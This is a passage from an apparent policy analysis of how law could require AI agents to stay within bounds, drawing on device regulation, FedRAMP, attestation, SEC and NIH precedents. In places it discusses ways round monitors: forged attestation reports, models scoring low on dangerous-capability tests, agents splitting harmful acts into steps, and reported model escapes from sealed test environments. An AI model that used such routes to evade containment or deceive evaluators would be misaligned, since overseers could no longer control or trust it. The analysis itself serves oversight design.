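Article 25 would not cover the tools that the firm added to its agent in the earlier example. Paying suppliers is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, and the agent's purpose stayed the same from March to May while it gained access to email, contracts and attachments. A rule based on purpose can therefore fail to cover an expansion in what a system can access. US device law might cover such changes better, because a change that could significantly affect safety requires a new submission even if the intended use stays the same.

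The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers. Nobody yet knows from experience whether deployers will notice when they become providers.

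### General models and unlicensed deployers

Device law gives defenders of external limits a partial precedent for premise 1, the claim that the law covers what a deployed system can do. FDA has judged products in a stated setting for decades, and nobody asks a scalpel's maker to prove that it could never hurt anyone. But FDA asks whether a device is safe and effective for its intended use, whereas a bounded-operation requirement concerns whether a system can do anything beyond its specification. Evidence that the skin software diagnoses moles accurately would not show that it can do nothing else.

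Device law can allow off-label use partly because most devices do only a few things. The skin software can misjudge a lesion in the mouth, but it can't send messages to the patient's bank. A general model has no comparable natural limit. Its seller can also avoid device law simply by declaring no medical purpose, although FDA could still infer one from the model's design or how it is sold.

Even for software with a medical function, the declared use can matter more than how people rely on it. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) describes FDA's January 2026 guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions. When deciding whether such software counted as a device, FDA previously considered how automated it was and how little time the doctor had. The new guidance drops that discussion. This may be reasonable for a tool that offers a doctor recommendations to weigh, but a law meant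 to bound AI systems could hardly leave out how much a system does without a person.

FDA acknowledges that generative AI strains the concept of intended use, and it released a discussion paper on the subject in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), FDA says these devices can accept open-ended inputs, perform several subtasks and produce variable outputs. They can also change when somebody alters the underlying model, the prompts, the material the model retrieves or the software that coordinates its work. These traits make a device's intended use harder to confine. A device can begin a conversation by giving a patient information and end it by directing the patient to act, so FDA is considering how to assess risk over realistic conversations instead of single answers.

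The paper considers a risk framework based on how autonomous a device is and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also considers a "competency assessment", which FDA (2026) describes as inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. Before the device reached patients, the maker would test it against non-clinical benchmarks, then seek clinical confirmation that it performs as intended. FDA is asking whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

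That trade may suit a device that can harm only one patient at a time, because monitoring can detect a pattern before many people are hurt. It is the wrong trade if a single action could exceed the legal ceiling on harm. Another weakness of a competency assessment is that it measures how well a system does its job, not what else the system can do. An invoice agent could be excellent at paying invoices and also be capable of sending confidential contracts to strangers.

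None of this is FDA policy yet. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper sets no regulatory expectations. FDA set an October 19, 2026 deadline for comments. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026) reports that both British and American regulators are still developing their frameworks.

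The analogy is weakest when applied to users. Section 396 gives the freedom to use devices off-label to health care practitioners, who have training, a duty to a particular patient and a licence they can lose. Most people who deploy AI agents have none of these. The employee who connects supplier email to the invoice agent may work in accounts, and no professional board will review the decision. If an AI law allowed off-label use without requiring users to be licensed, the developer's declared use would restrict almost nobody. ControlAI's proposed application licence would partly fill this gap by making companies declare their purposes.

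Licensing would not make a system bounded, though. A licence gives the deployer a reason to behave well and identifies whom the authorities should punish. The bank's payment limit, by contrast, prevents the forty-first payment regardless of how anyone at the firm behaves.

### A change control plan for the invoice agent

Change control plans transfer to AI agents much better than intended use does. A plan would specify in advance which changes are small enough to make without a new review, so the firm would not have to freeze its agent.

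The description of modifications might allow the firm to install security updates, upgrade its accounting software to a newer version from the same supplier, and move to a newer model from the same developer. It would exclude new destinations, wider permissions and higher payment limits. Where the device rule requires every change to stay within the intended use, the rule for agents would require every change to keep the agent's effects within B, the set of effects the law permits.

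For a software update, the protocol would require the firm to compare every tool definition with the approved one and then attempt the actions the limits forbid, including a forty-first payment. For a new model, it would also require a test in a sealed copy of the enclosure, with planted flaws for the model to find. The acceptance criterion could be that no forbidden action succeeds and that the new model finds no planted flaw that the approved model missed. If the new model failed, the firm would keep the old one or prepare a new safety case.

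The impact assessment would estimate what could happen if a test missed something. For example, a new model that got past the gateway could run up a large computing bill, but it could not release more than $400,000 a day as long as the bank's limits held.

The supplier email tool would fall outside this plan and need a full review. A fixed message confirming each payment might be suitable for a later version of the plan, once a reviewer had approved the wording and the list of addresses.

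FDA's preference for a small number of specific changes makes even more sense for agents. If a plan allows k changes that the firm can make or leave out independently, there are 2^k configurations, so five changes give 32 and ten give 1,024. Testing each change separately would not cover the combinations, so the regulator should limit the number of changes and require the firm to test the agent with all the permitted additions in place. If a change replaces a component, such as the model, the firm would also have to test the remaining configurations that differ in what the agent can reach.

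A fixed baseline also matters when one firm relies on another's approval. ControlAI proposes granting a licence automatically to any application substantially similar to one already licensed. If each system only has to resemble the one before it, the tenth could be very different from anything a regulator examined. A version of the predicate rule in section 515C would prevent this by allowing comparisons only with systems that a regulator had reviewed.

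Part of the medical device approach needs more adjustment because a device maker writes the plan, makes the changes and answers for the results, whereas several parties can change the invoice agent. The developer replaces the model, the accounting supplier changes its tools and the firm grants permissions. The firm can promise to test a new model before using it only if the developer gives notice and keeps the old one running in the meantime. The regulator would therefore need to make the developer's notice a condition of the firm's plan, and suspend the plan's permission for model changes if the developer stopped giving notice.

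## Certifying and monitoring the deployment environment

Under a change control plan, a firm must test its agent after each change, but a regulator still has to know that the firm ran the tests and that the limits stayed in force afterwards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aerospace maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. They warn against "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already wanted to believe.

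The regulator needs evidence from the running system. The usual ranking of evidence, from weakest to strongest, is the operator's statement, an audit on one day, an audit over a period, automated checks of the settings, active tests, and hardware attestation. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a record of the software a machine has loaded.

### Statements, audits and tests

The easiest evidence to produce is a statement, signed by a manager, that the invoice agent's firewall allows only three hosts. A penalty for false statements deters lying but does little to prevent honest mistakes. For example, Anthropic and Irregular could both have signed in good faith that their test machines were offline.

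In a one-day audit, an outside auditor reads the firewall's settings and compares them with the safety case. Under SOC 2, a widely used standard for auditing companies that handle other firms' data, this kind of audit produces a Type I report. The report shows that the settings were right on the day of the audit, which the firm usually knows in advance.

For a SOC 2 Type II report, an auditor tests whether controls worked throughout a period, often six months or a year, usually by checking a sample. Suppose a firm changed its agents' permissions 300 times in a year and got six of the changes wrong. An auditor who examined 25 changes at random would miss all six about 59% of the time. Sampling is good at detecting frequent mistakes but often misses rare ones, and one mistake may be enough to defeat a limit.

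An automated check can cover every setting. A program compares the firewall rules with a stored copy of the specification every day or every hour. However, it checks only the rules, so it would not detect that correct rules were installed on the wrong machine, where they block nothing.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying the cloud services that federal agencies use, requires a provider that documents a firewall to show first that the blocking rules are in place and then that traffic is actually being blocked (*Independent Verification and Validation*, 2026). For the second step, it suggests figures on how much traffic the firewall blocks and how much it lets through. These figures are better evidence than the rules alone, but a firewall that blocks thousands of connections a day could still allow a harmful one that the agent hasn't tried yet.

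In an active test, the tester attempts a forbidden action and confirms that it fails. The tester has to rule out other reasons for failure, because a connection to a host that is switched off looks much like a blocked one. The simplest way is to connect to a host the tester controls, first from the agent's environment and then from an unrestricted machine. If only the second connection arrives, something is blocking the agent. Active tests cover only the actions somebody thought of trying, and some actions are too dangerous to try, such as telling a drug pump to exceed its maximum dose while it is connected to a patient.

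### Hardware attestation

The firm could fake much of this evidence because it controls the software that produces it. For example, someone could alter the checking program so that it always reported that the firewall was configured correctly. With attestation, part of the evidence comes from hardware that the firm didn't make and can't easily change.

Suppose the firm's spending gateway runs on a server with a security chip. Attestation then has three steps.

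1. **Measurement.** As the server starts, each program computes a hash of the next one before running it and sends the hash to the chip. The chip keeps a single running value, r. When a new hash m arrives, the chip replaces r with H(r, m), where H is itself a hash function. No program can set r directly, so its final value depends on everything the server loaded and the order in which it loaded it. Changing one character of the gateway's code gives a different result.
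2. **The signed report.** The verifier, who might work for the regulator or the bank, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs r and that number together, using a private key that it never reveals. The random number prevents the firm from sending a report it saved last month, and a certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the random number, then compares r with the value that the approved software should produce.

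The result can control access as well as inform people. If the bank issued the agent's fifteen-minute access token only to a gateway that had just passed the check, a firm that replaced the gateway would lose access within fifteen minutes.

A match proves that the approved code started on that machine, but not that the code is safe. If the approved version of a gateway has a mistake in its price list, every server that starts it will still produce the approved value. The usefulness of attestation therefore depends on how well somebody examined the code beforehand, which is easier if the program is small, as Anderson wanted. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, calls formal proof the gold standard for establishing what software will do. Attestation could then show that a machine had started the same code that the proof covers.

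The server needs to measure the gateway's settings as well as its program. If it doesn't measure the file that contains the $500 limit, someone can change the limit to $5,000 and the report will still match. Because the measurement is taken at startup, it won't reveal an attacker who takes over the gateway later. Every security update changes the measurement, so the verifier needs an up-to-date list of approved versions.

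Attestation also gives no information about machines that don't take part. A thief running a stolen copy of the model sends no report, and neither does a second server in the same firm that bypasses the gateway. The verifier therefore can't tell from the reports it receives whether such machines exist.

Research published in 2025 weakened the guarantee further. Several teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets the hardware was supposed to protect, in some cases including the keys that sign the reports. Anyone with such a key can forge a matching report. This matters most when the firm owns the server, because the party the regulator is checking then has physical access. A firm that rents the server from a cloud provider would need help from the provider's staff to extract the keys, so a regulator that relies on attestation might reasonably insist on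 rented machines.

Attestation usually ranks highest, but it doesn't replace an active test. For important limits, the regulator would want both attestation, which can show that the approved firewall program started, and an active test, which can show that a connection failed.

### FedRAMP

FedRAMP is the closest working precedent for certifying external limits, because it assesses firewalls, permissions and settings. It has also tried both ways of certifying such limits.

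FedRAMP describes its older process, Rev5, as a "point-in-time assessment based primarily on a review of filed paperwork". FedRAMP (2025) reports that it assigned nearly all its staff to a backlog of reviews before it cut the final review time to under 30 days.

FedRAMP-certified providers must have an independent assessment at least once a year, but under Rev5 the assessor has to cover each control only once every three years, unless it is listed for yearly assessment. Network boundary protection is listed for Class C and Class D, the two most demanding of the four classes, but not for Class B. FedRAMP recommends that providers include every control in each assessment.

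The replacement, FedRAMP 20x, relies on continuous checking. Under the pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, providers had to check machine-based resources at least every seven days, or every three days under the stricter version, and everything else at least every three months. If the checking process failed, the provider had to treat that as a security weakness, which is sensible because a monitor that has stopped working reports no faults.

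The independent assessor's job also changed from examining each setting to examining the provider's checking process, including whether it covered every resource the provider had listed. The assessor could no longer use screenshots and printed configurations as evidence, except to judge the process that produced them. The assessor reported findings but did not recommend a decision, which FedRAMP kept for itself.

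FedRAMP published permanent rules in June 2026. The provisions that FedRAMP (2026) sets out for certification become stricter with each class:

| Class | Automated checks for each security indicator | Record of past results |
|---|---|---|
| A | optional | optional |
| B | at least one recommended | recommended |
| C | at least two required | at least 6 months required |
| D | at least four required | at least 18 months required |

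A service too new to have such a record can be certified if it has the means to collect one and agrees to do so. For Class A, a provider can use a SOC 2 Type II report from the past twelve months as its main evidence.

Several of FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) correspond closely to the external limits on an AI agent. These include restricting inbound and outbound network traffic, giving each user or device access only to what it needs, and reviewing settings for drift. None of the indicators is like a limit of 40 payments a day, which depends on what a particular customer does with the service.

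The new system is too new for anyone to say from experience whether continuous checking prevents more breaches than the old paperwork did. According to FedRAMP (2026), its second pilot received 14 qualifying submissions and produced its first authorisations in March 2026. FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full Class C certification under 20x on November 2 and was still consulting on pilot requirements for Class D that autumn. Enforcement of the new rules begins on January 1, 2027. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* gives June 11, 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 certifications, while existing ones will remain active until at least the end of 2028.

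In one of its active tests, FedRAMP sends a message every quarter to the email inbox that providers must maintain for urgent security messages, and checks who responds. After the July 2026 test, some providers still hadn't replied even when FedRAMP asked their government customers to contact them. FedRAMP (2026) gave them until August 4 to submit a plan for fixing the problem, or lose their certification the next day. A signed statement would probably not have revealed that these companies were failing to meet even this simple requirement.

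Under FedRAMP, each agency must still decide whether its own use of an authorised service is acceptable. Many people inside and outside government wrongly believed that an authorisation meant the whole federal government had accepted the risk. A certificate covering the invoice agent's servers could be misread in the same way. If the firm rents the servers from a certified cloud provider, it has good evidence about the provider's part of the system, but none about the three firewall rules that the firm wrote itself.

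### What infrequent checks cost

Suppose a limit is equally likely to fail at any time between checks, and each failure lasts until the next check. If checks are T apart, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 on average, which is about six months for an annual audit and twelve hours for a daily check.

The share of time a limit spends out of force also depends on how often it fails. With λ failures a year, and a repair at every check that finds one, this share is

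1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

which is close to λT/2 when failures are rare. The table applies the formula to 1,000 firms with one limit each, on the illustrative assumption that each limit fails once in ten years on average. The first five intervals are ones that FedRAMP has used for different purposes.

| Time between checks | Average time a failure goes unnoticed | Firms with a failed limit at any moment, on average |
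|---|---|---|
| 3 years | about a year and a half | 136 |
| 1 year | about 6 months | 48 |
| 3 months | about 6.5 weeks | 12 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 1 |
| 3 days | 36 hours | 0.4 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 0.1 |

Moving from annual to weekly checks makes much more difference than moving from weekly to daily. But FedRAMP says a 20x service's documents "always" reflect its current status, which overstates how current they are when the service runs its checks every three days.

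Frequent checks can find faults quickly even if each check is unreliable. If checks are a time T apart and each has a probability d of finding a given fault, the average time to discovery is T(1/d − 1/2). An annual audit with a 50% chance of finding a given fault leaves it in place for 18 months on average, whereas a daily check with the same chance leaves it for 36 hours. This works only if a check that misses a fault today might find it tomorrow. Daily checks won't find a fault in the agent's email access if they never test that access.

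Repair time adds to the average exposure, so a firm that takes eight months to fix its settings would reduce its exposure only from 14 months to 8 by moving from annual to daily checks.

The calculation also assumes that failures are accidental. A firm that loosens its limits on purpose can restore them the day before a scheduled audit. Surprise inspections prevent this, but they take longer to find accidental failures. If inspections come at random times, once a year on average, the mean wait for the next one is a year, compared with six months for scheduled annual audits. A regulator can avoid this trade-off by requiring frequent automated checks and adding a few surprise inspections.

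A limit that fails between checks matters more for an AI agent than for most software, because an agent can act so quickly. With daily checks, a failure would go unnoticed for twelve hours on average. If the bank's limit of 40 payments a day failed, an agent under an attacker's control could make 5,000 payments of $10,000 in that time, for a total of $50 million. If the $10,000 ceiling failed instead, the agent could send that much in a single payment, and a check a minute later would be too late to prevent it.

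It is better for the agent to lose its permissions unless a check has just succeeded. The firm's short-lived access tokens make this fairly easy, since the issuing service can run an automated check before each renewal. With fifteen-minute tokens, the same attacker working at the same rate could make about 104 payments, worth roughly $1 million, before the token expired. The agent would also stop if the monitor broke, so it would not keep running unchecked. The drawback is that a fault in the monitor would halt the firm's payments, which could delay money owed to suppliers.

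### Who would do the checking

Checking 1,000 firms with one agent each every day would take 365,000 checks a year. People can't do that many, so each firm's software would have to run the checks and send the results to somebody outside the firm. The bank could also report its own limits directly, since it holds the setting for the 40 payments and has less reason than the firm to misreport it.

An independent auditor would then examine the checking process, as FedRAMP's assessors do, and the regulator could inspect a few firms itself. If a tenth of 1,000 firms were sending false results, the regulator would almost certainly find some cheating by inspecting 50 firms a year. But each cheating firm would have only a 5% chance of being inspected that year. If cheating saved a firm $10,000 a year, the fine would have to exceed $200,000 to deter a firm that cared only about money.

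Auditors have a conflict of interest because the company they examine usually chooses and pays them. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in July 2026, is the strongest audit law so far and addresses part of this problem. The company still picks the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

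Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Act generally follows the laws in California and New York, but that only Illinois requires an independent audit. Large frontier developers must be audited annually, starting in 2028 at the earliest. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

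The audit duty does not extend to the firms that use these models, so the auditor would never examine the firewall of a firm that connects the invoice model to its bank account. The Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which means the model's developer is the one deploying it, not the firm.

The Act does cover some external limits inside the developer's own business. A developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it secures unreleased model weights and how it manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The audit therefore extends to the kind of environment in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems. But the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which a developer could do with a weak framework. The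 audit provision doesn't require an attempt to get through the developer's network limits. Audits are annual, so a lapse that began at a random time would go unnoticed for six months on average, unless the developer found it first.

Other American proposals also concentrate on developers. DLA Piper (2026) describes a discussion draft of a federal "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license independent verification organisations and large frontier developers would hire them for audits. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. In its 2025 form, California's AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. The bill would not itself require any company to have an audit.

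The AI companies' own commitments also cover developers but not the customers who deploy their systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a developer every week could notice an open network connection long before an annual auditor would. But the invoice agent's firewall and bank limits belong to a customer, so an evaluator at the developer cannot see them.

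## Three ways to write the requirement, tested on hard cases

The developer and the deployer each see only part of the system, so a bounded-operation requirement has to specify who must prove what, and which kinds of limit count as proof. Three rules cover most of the possibilities.

Under Rule A, external limits can satisfy the requirement: "An AI system is bounded if an independent assessor has verified that the external limits in its safety case are in force."

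Rule B requires intrinsic bounds: "An AI system is bounded if its developer has shown that the model cannot cause harm above the legal ceiling in any realistic setting, even after fine-tuning."

Rule C uses both external limits and an intrinsic bound. It reads, "The deployer must show that a named deployment stays below the legal ceiling, and may rely on external limits that it controls, tests and reviews. But the developer must show an intrinsic bound against catastrophic harm before the weights leave its control or before anyone uses the model where one action could cause such harm."

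We assume that whichever rule the legislature picks is the only way to comply. We also assume that the legal ceiling is $1 million of harm a day from one deployment, and that "catastrophic" means mass deaths or damage on a similar scale.

Regulators of stock trading and of genetic engineering have already faced versions of this choice.

### The SEC's market access rule

Customers reach American stock exchanges through brokers. Some brokers used to let customers' computers send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's identity, without any checks. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 to limit the financial exposure this creates, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). According to *Market Access*, published by FINRA, which oversees brokers, the rule effectively ended this "naked" access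 by requiring brokers to apply their controls before each trade.

The text of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to do the following:

- reject an order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- reject an order whose price or size is out of range, or that looks like a duplicate
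- restrict access to people and accounts the broker has approved.

These limits are external and apply in the same way however the customer's trading program works. The rule requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't adjust its own limits. The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

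This is a good precedent for accepting external limits, but it sets a lower standard than a bounded-operation requirement. A broker needs controls that are reasonably designed, whereas an AI company would have to show that its system *cannot* exceed the ceiling. Trading limits are also easier to enforce, because every order has to pass through a broker to reach the exchange, and the broker can put a dollar value on it first. An AI agent may act through a dozen services, and some of the harm it could do has no obvious dollar value.

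### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

The rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened, though Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to market. The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and didn't test the function again. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on the old function. When orders carrying that flag reached the eighth server, the old function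 started up and kept sending orders, because it no longer had a working counter.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and ended up with roughly $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

Many of these trades went into an account with a $2 million limit. The total was more than 3,000 times that amount, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Staff could use a monitoring tool to watch positions build up, but it didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Most of Knight's automatic checks on orders came before the router, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Knight's checks therefore failed the second of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, that the check must always be invoked.

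Rule A would protect against this only if "verified" meant that the assessor had tried to exceed the limit. An assessor who only read the account's settings would have found the specified $2 million limit. Knight's own reviews had a related weakness. According to the SEC (2013), Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, instead of asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

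The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The fine was under 3% of what the error had already cost Knight. Even without the fine, the company had a strong financial reason to connect its limits properly, but it didn't. A deployer whose agent mainly harms strangers would have less reason to be careful.

### NIH's rules for modified organisms

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires laboratories it funds to follow its guidelines for experiments that put new DNA into living things. The guidelines recognise both external (physical) and intrinsic (biological) containment. Physical containment means sealed cabinets, filtered air and careful working practices, set at four biosafety levels. Biological containment means using an organism that would be unlikely to survive or spread if it got out.

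NIH (2024) assesses the two separately so that laboratories can combine them. For bacteria, it judges the host and the vector (the piece of DNA or virus that carries the new gene) as one system. A Host-Vector 1 system gives moderate containment. In a Host-Vector 2 system, the chance of escape must be below 1 in 100 million under specified conditions. When the vector is a plasmid (a small loop of DNA), at most one host cell in 100 million may maintain the inserted DNA in laboratory conditions that imitate the natural environment.

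A laboratory can trade physical containment for biological containment, or the reverse. If an experiment calls for Biosafety Level 3 and a Host-Vector 2 system, the laboratory may use the less secure Host-Vector 1 system with Level 4 equipment. If it calls for Level 4 and Host-Vector 1, the laboratory may use Level 3 equipment with a Host-Vector 2 system. The exchange is limited to one step, and only the equipment level can change, so the building and working practices must stay at the original level.

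This is close to what Rule C needs, but there is no equivalent number for AI. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 million, a tester needs about 300 million trials without a failure. A dense bacterial culture has about a billion cells per millilitre, so a third of a millilitre provides enough trials. For an AI model at five cents a trial, the same test would cost $15 million, and the result would apply only to prompts like those in the test. Unlike bacteria, an AI system could also read the safety rules or look for flaws in its containment.

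Volume matters even when the escape rate is very low. A litre of the same culture contains about a trillion cells, so at an escape rate of 1 in 100 million, 10,000 of them could survive. NIH has separate physical containment rules for cultures above ten litres.

Two other parts of the guidelines would carry over to AI more easily. Certification of a host-vector system does not extend to modified versions, so a laboratory that makes even a minor change has to submit data showing that the change has not weakened containment. NIH can also withdraw a certification, and laboratories then generally have to move the DNA to another system or increase their physical containment. A regulator could do the same with an AI model that runs on its developer's servers, but not with one whose weights have been published, because nobody knows who has copies.

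### Five cases

The table applies each rule to five systems. The invoice agent is the one the firm approved in January, with all four limits working. The open weights are those of a capable general-purpose model. The developer publishes them with a recommended container, a software environment that blocks network access. The protein model only predicts the shapes of proteins and runs on an ordinary computer connected to the internet. The frontier model is its developer's most capable, and researchers study it on machines with no outside connection. In the last case, the deployer gives an approved agent a tool for sending email.

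| Case | Rule A (external limits) | Rule B (intrinsic bounds) | Rule C (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Bounded. An assessor can test all four limits. | Not bounded. Another firm could let the same model make much larger payments. | Bounded, if tests suggest the model can't get around the limits. Direct losses stop at $400,000 a day. |
| Open weights with a recommended container | Not bounded on publication, because there is no container in force to verify. A user who installs it can qualify. | Bounded only if the model stays below the ceiling after fine-tuning. The container makes no difference. | The developer may publish only if the model can't cause a catastrophe after fine-tuning. Each user must then deal with smaller harms. |
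| Protein model without isolation | Not bounded. It has no external limits to verify. | Bounded, if the evidence shows that it can only predict structures. | Bounded. The deployer can cite the developer's evidence and needs no isolation. |
| Frontier model in an isolated laboratory | Bounded, if tests confirm the isolation. | Not bounded. The model could exceed the ceiling elsewhere. | Bounded only if another barrier would hold after one had failed. |
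| Approved agent with a new mail tool | Bounded again once the safety case lists the tool and an assessor has verified the new settings. | No change, because the model is the same. | Not bounded until the deployer has reviewed the whole agent with the tool attached. |

Rule A works poorly for the protein model. It would require a university to build a firewall around a program that can't use a network connection, without making the public any safer.

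Rule A permits the mail tool and so allows integration drift. The firm adds the tool to its safety case, the assessor finds that the settings match, and the agent can now send competitors' contracts to a stranger. UC San Diego's *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* tells researchers to get their biosafety committee to approve an amendment before they introduce new biological materials, new procedures or a new location. Rule C would likewise require approval before the firm adds the mail tool, although a change control plan could exempt smaller changes.

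The recommended container fails under all three rules because the user can choose not to run it. Leaving it out is free, and even safeguards inside a published model can be removed for little money. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Developers could still publish the weights of some models. The same paper proposes letting anyone download small teaching models, because an altered copy of a weak model can't do much damage, and Rule C would allow that too.

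The laboratory is the hardest case for Rule C because the result depends on what "could" means in "one action could cause such harm". If a regulator ignores the isolation, almost any frontier model could qualify as dangerous, and researchers could not lawfully study the models that most need study. If the regulator assumes the isolation works perfectly, no action could cause harm outside the laboratory, and the condition has no effect.

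Under a sensible reading between these two, the regulator should ask what one action could do if any single fault had disabled part of the containment. A mistake in a template that sets both the firewall and the credentials would count as a single fault. OpenAI's models got out of a sealed test environment in July 2026 through a previously unknown flaw, so a laboratory that relies on one piece of software would not pass. A laboratory might pass if its machines have no network hardware and its staff screen every file that leaves. The model could still try to get out by persuading the researchers who talk to it.

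### Feasibility and cost

Rule A is the only one of the three that a regulator could enforce next year. The tests exist, auditors already do similar work, and a firm can usually fix a failed limit in an afternoon. But the cost of Rule A grows with the number of deployments. Suppose verifying one deployment costs $20,000 and proving an intrinsic bound for one model costs $10 million. Rule A is then cheaper only for models with fewer than 500 deployments. A popular model has far more, so Rule B could cost society less in total, if anyone could meet it.

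The evidence on filtering and unlearning suggests that nobody can yet measure the limits of a capable general-purpose model. The Institute for Security and Technology observes, in its comments on a proposed framework for frontier AI, that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even cyber capability. The framework would leave a US government centre to develop these methods later with the companies it measures. Even *A Narrow Path*, which popularised the phrase "no unbounded AIs", lists a "science and metrology of intelligence" among the things people still have to build.

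Supporters of Rule B can accept all this and still want the rule. They may say that if nobody can show that a powerful model is safe in other hands, nobody should release one, and the developers can fund the missing research. This position is coherent, but it also rules out the invoice agent and every other useful deployment of the same model.

A legislature could let more models pass by raising Rule B's ceiling so that the rule covers only catastrophes. But a model that can't cause a catastrophe can still empty a company's bank account, and Rule B would no longer require anyone to prevent that.

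Rule B is also circular if it applies to development. A developer has to train a model before testing what it can do, so the proof can't be finished until after the training it is meant to authorise. The developer could offer a forecast from smaller models instead, but nobody can yet reliably predict a model's capabilities before training.

Rule C is the most burdensome of the three when both of its duties apply, because the developer needs evidence about the model and the deployer needs evidence about the surroundings. Most ordinary deployments would need only the deployer's evidence, plus some evidence that the model can't get past the limits. The rule's main weakness is that regulators have to decide which deployments could lead to a catastrophe, and companies will argue about every borderline case. Regulators would have to settle that definition early. The Institute for Security and Technology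 criticizes the framework it reviewed for using the term "severe risk" in several provisions without defining it. It also notes that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the definition of a reportable incident is still not settled.

### When a measurable proxy replaces the aim

Laws often regulate something easy to measure because the thing legislators care about is hard to measure. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls it "governance misspecification" when a legal rule "relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics". Such a rule can cover too much, too little, or both.

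One of its examples is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it was never legally in orbit. Another is a 1992 American law that made buyers of digital recording equipment pay royalties. Its definition of a digital music recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the first portable MP3 players arrived, an appeals court held that the law didn't cover them, because they copied from hard drives.

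Rule A uses a verified limit as a proxy for keeping harm below the ceiling. A firm could set its payment limit at $50 million a day, write that figure in its safety case and pass. A financial firm did something similar under the SEC's market access rule. According to Mondaq's *SEC Settles Charges With Firm for Market Access Rule Violations*, it set its controls "so high that it rendered them ineffective", and its orders disrupted the market at least fifteen times between late 2012 and mid-2014. The SEC could act because the rule requires *appropriate* thresholds. Rule A would need a similar word or, preferably, a link to the ceiling, which would bring it much closer to Rule C.

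Under Rule B, a model passes by doing badly on tests, and developers could train it to do that. A model trained to unlearn dangerous knowledge, for example, could pass while that knowledge was still present. This could happen without cheating if the developer kept trying methods until one produced a passing score.

Companies could exploit at least two phrases in Rule C. One is "leave its control". A developer might install its weights on a locked machine in a customer's office and claim that it still controlled them, although the customer could take the machine apart. The other is "one action", because an agent can often split a harmful act into several steps, none of which would be catastrophic alone.

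A better definition of "one action" would be everything a system can do before something stops it. This fits Adam Shimi's description of the alignment problem, which Mateusz uses to motivate Bounded AI. For Shimi, the difficulty is an effect on the world that nobody can interrupt and whose size is unknown. On this definition, Knight's 4 million trades count as one action, because no automatic control could stop them and people took 45 minutes to do so. An agent behind a gateway that checks every request would take much smaller actions. The definition therefore gives deployers a reason to add ways to stop a system quickly.

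The article on misspecification suggests relying less on proxies, reviewing rules often and putting the purpose of each rule in its text. A purpose clause would help a court decide whether the locked machine meets the requirement. But legislators can't do without proxies altogether. The article cites the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who points out that a speed limit of 55 is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some driving at 50 is dangerous. Similarly, a small firm that wants to automate its invoices needs a more specific rule than "keep the agent safe" to know in advance what it has to do.

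### ControlAI, developers and security engineers

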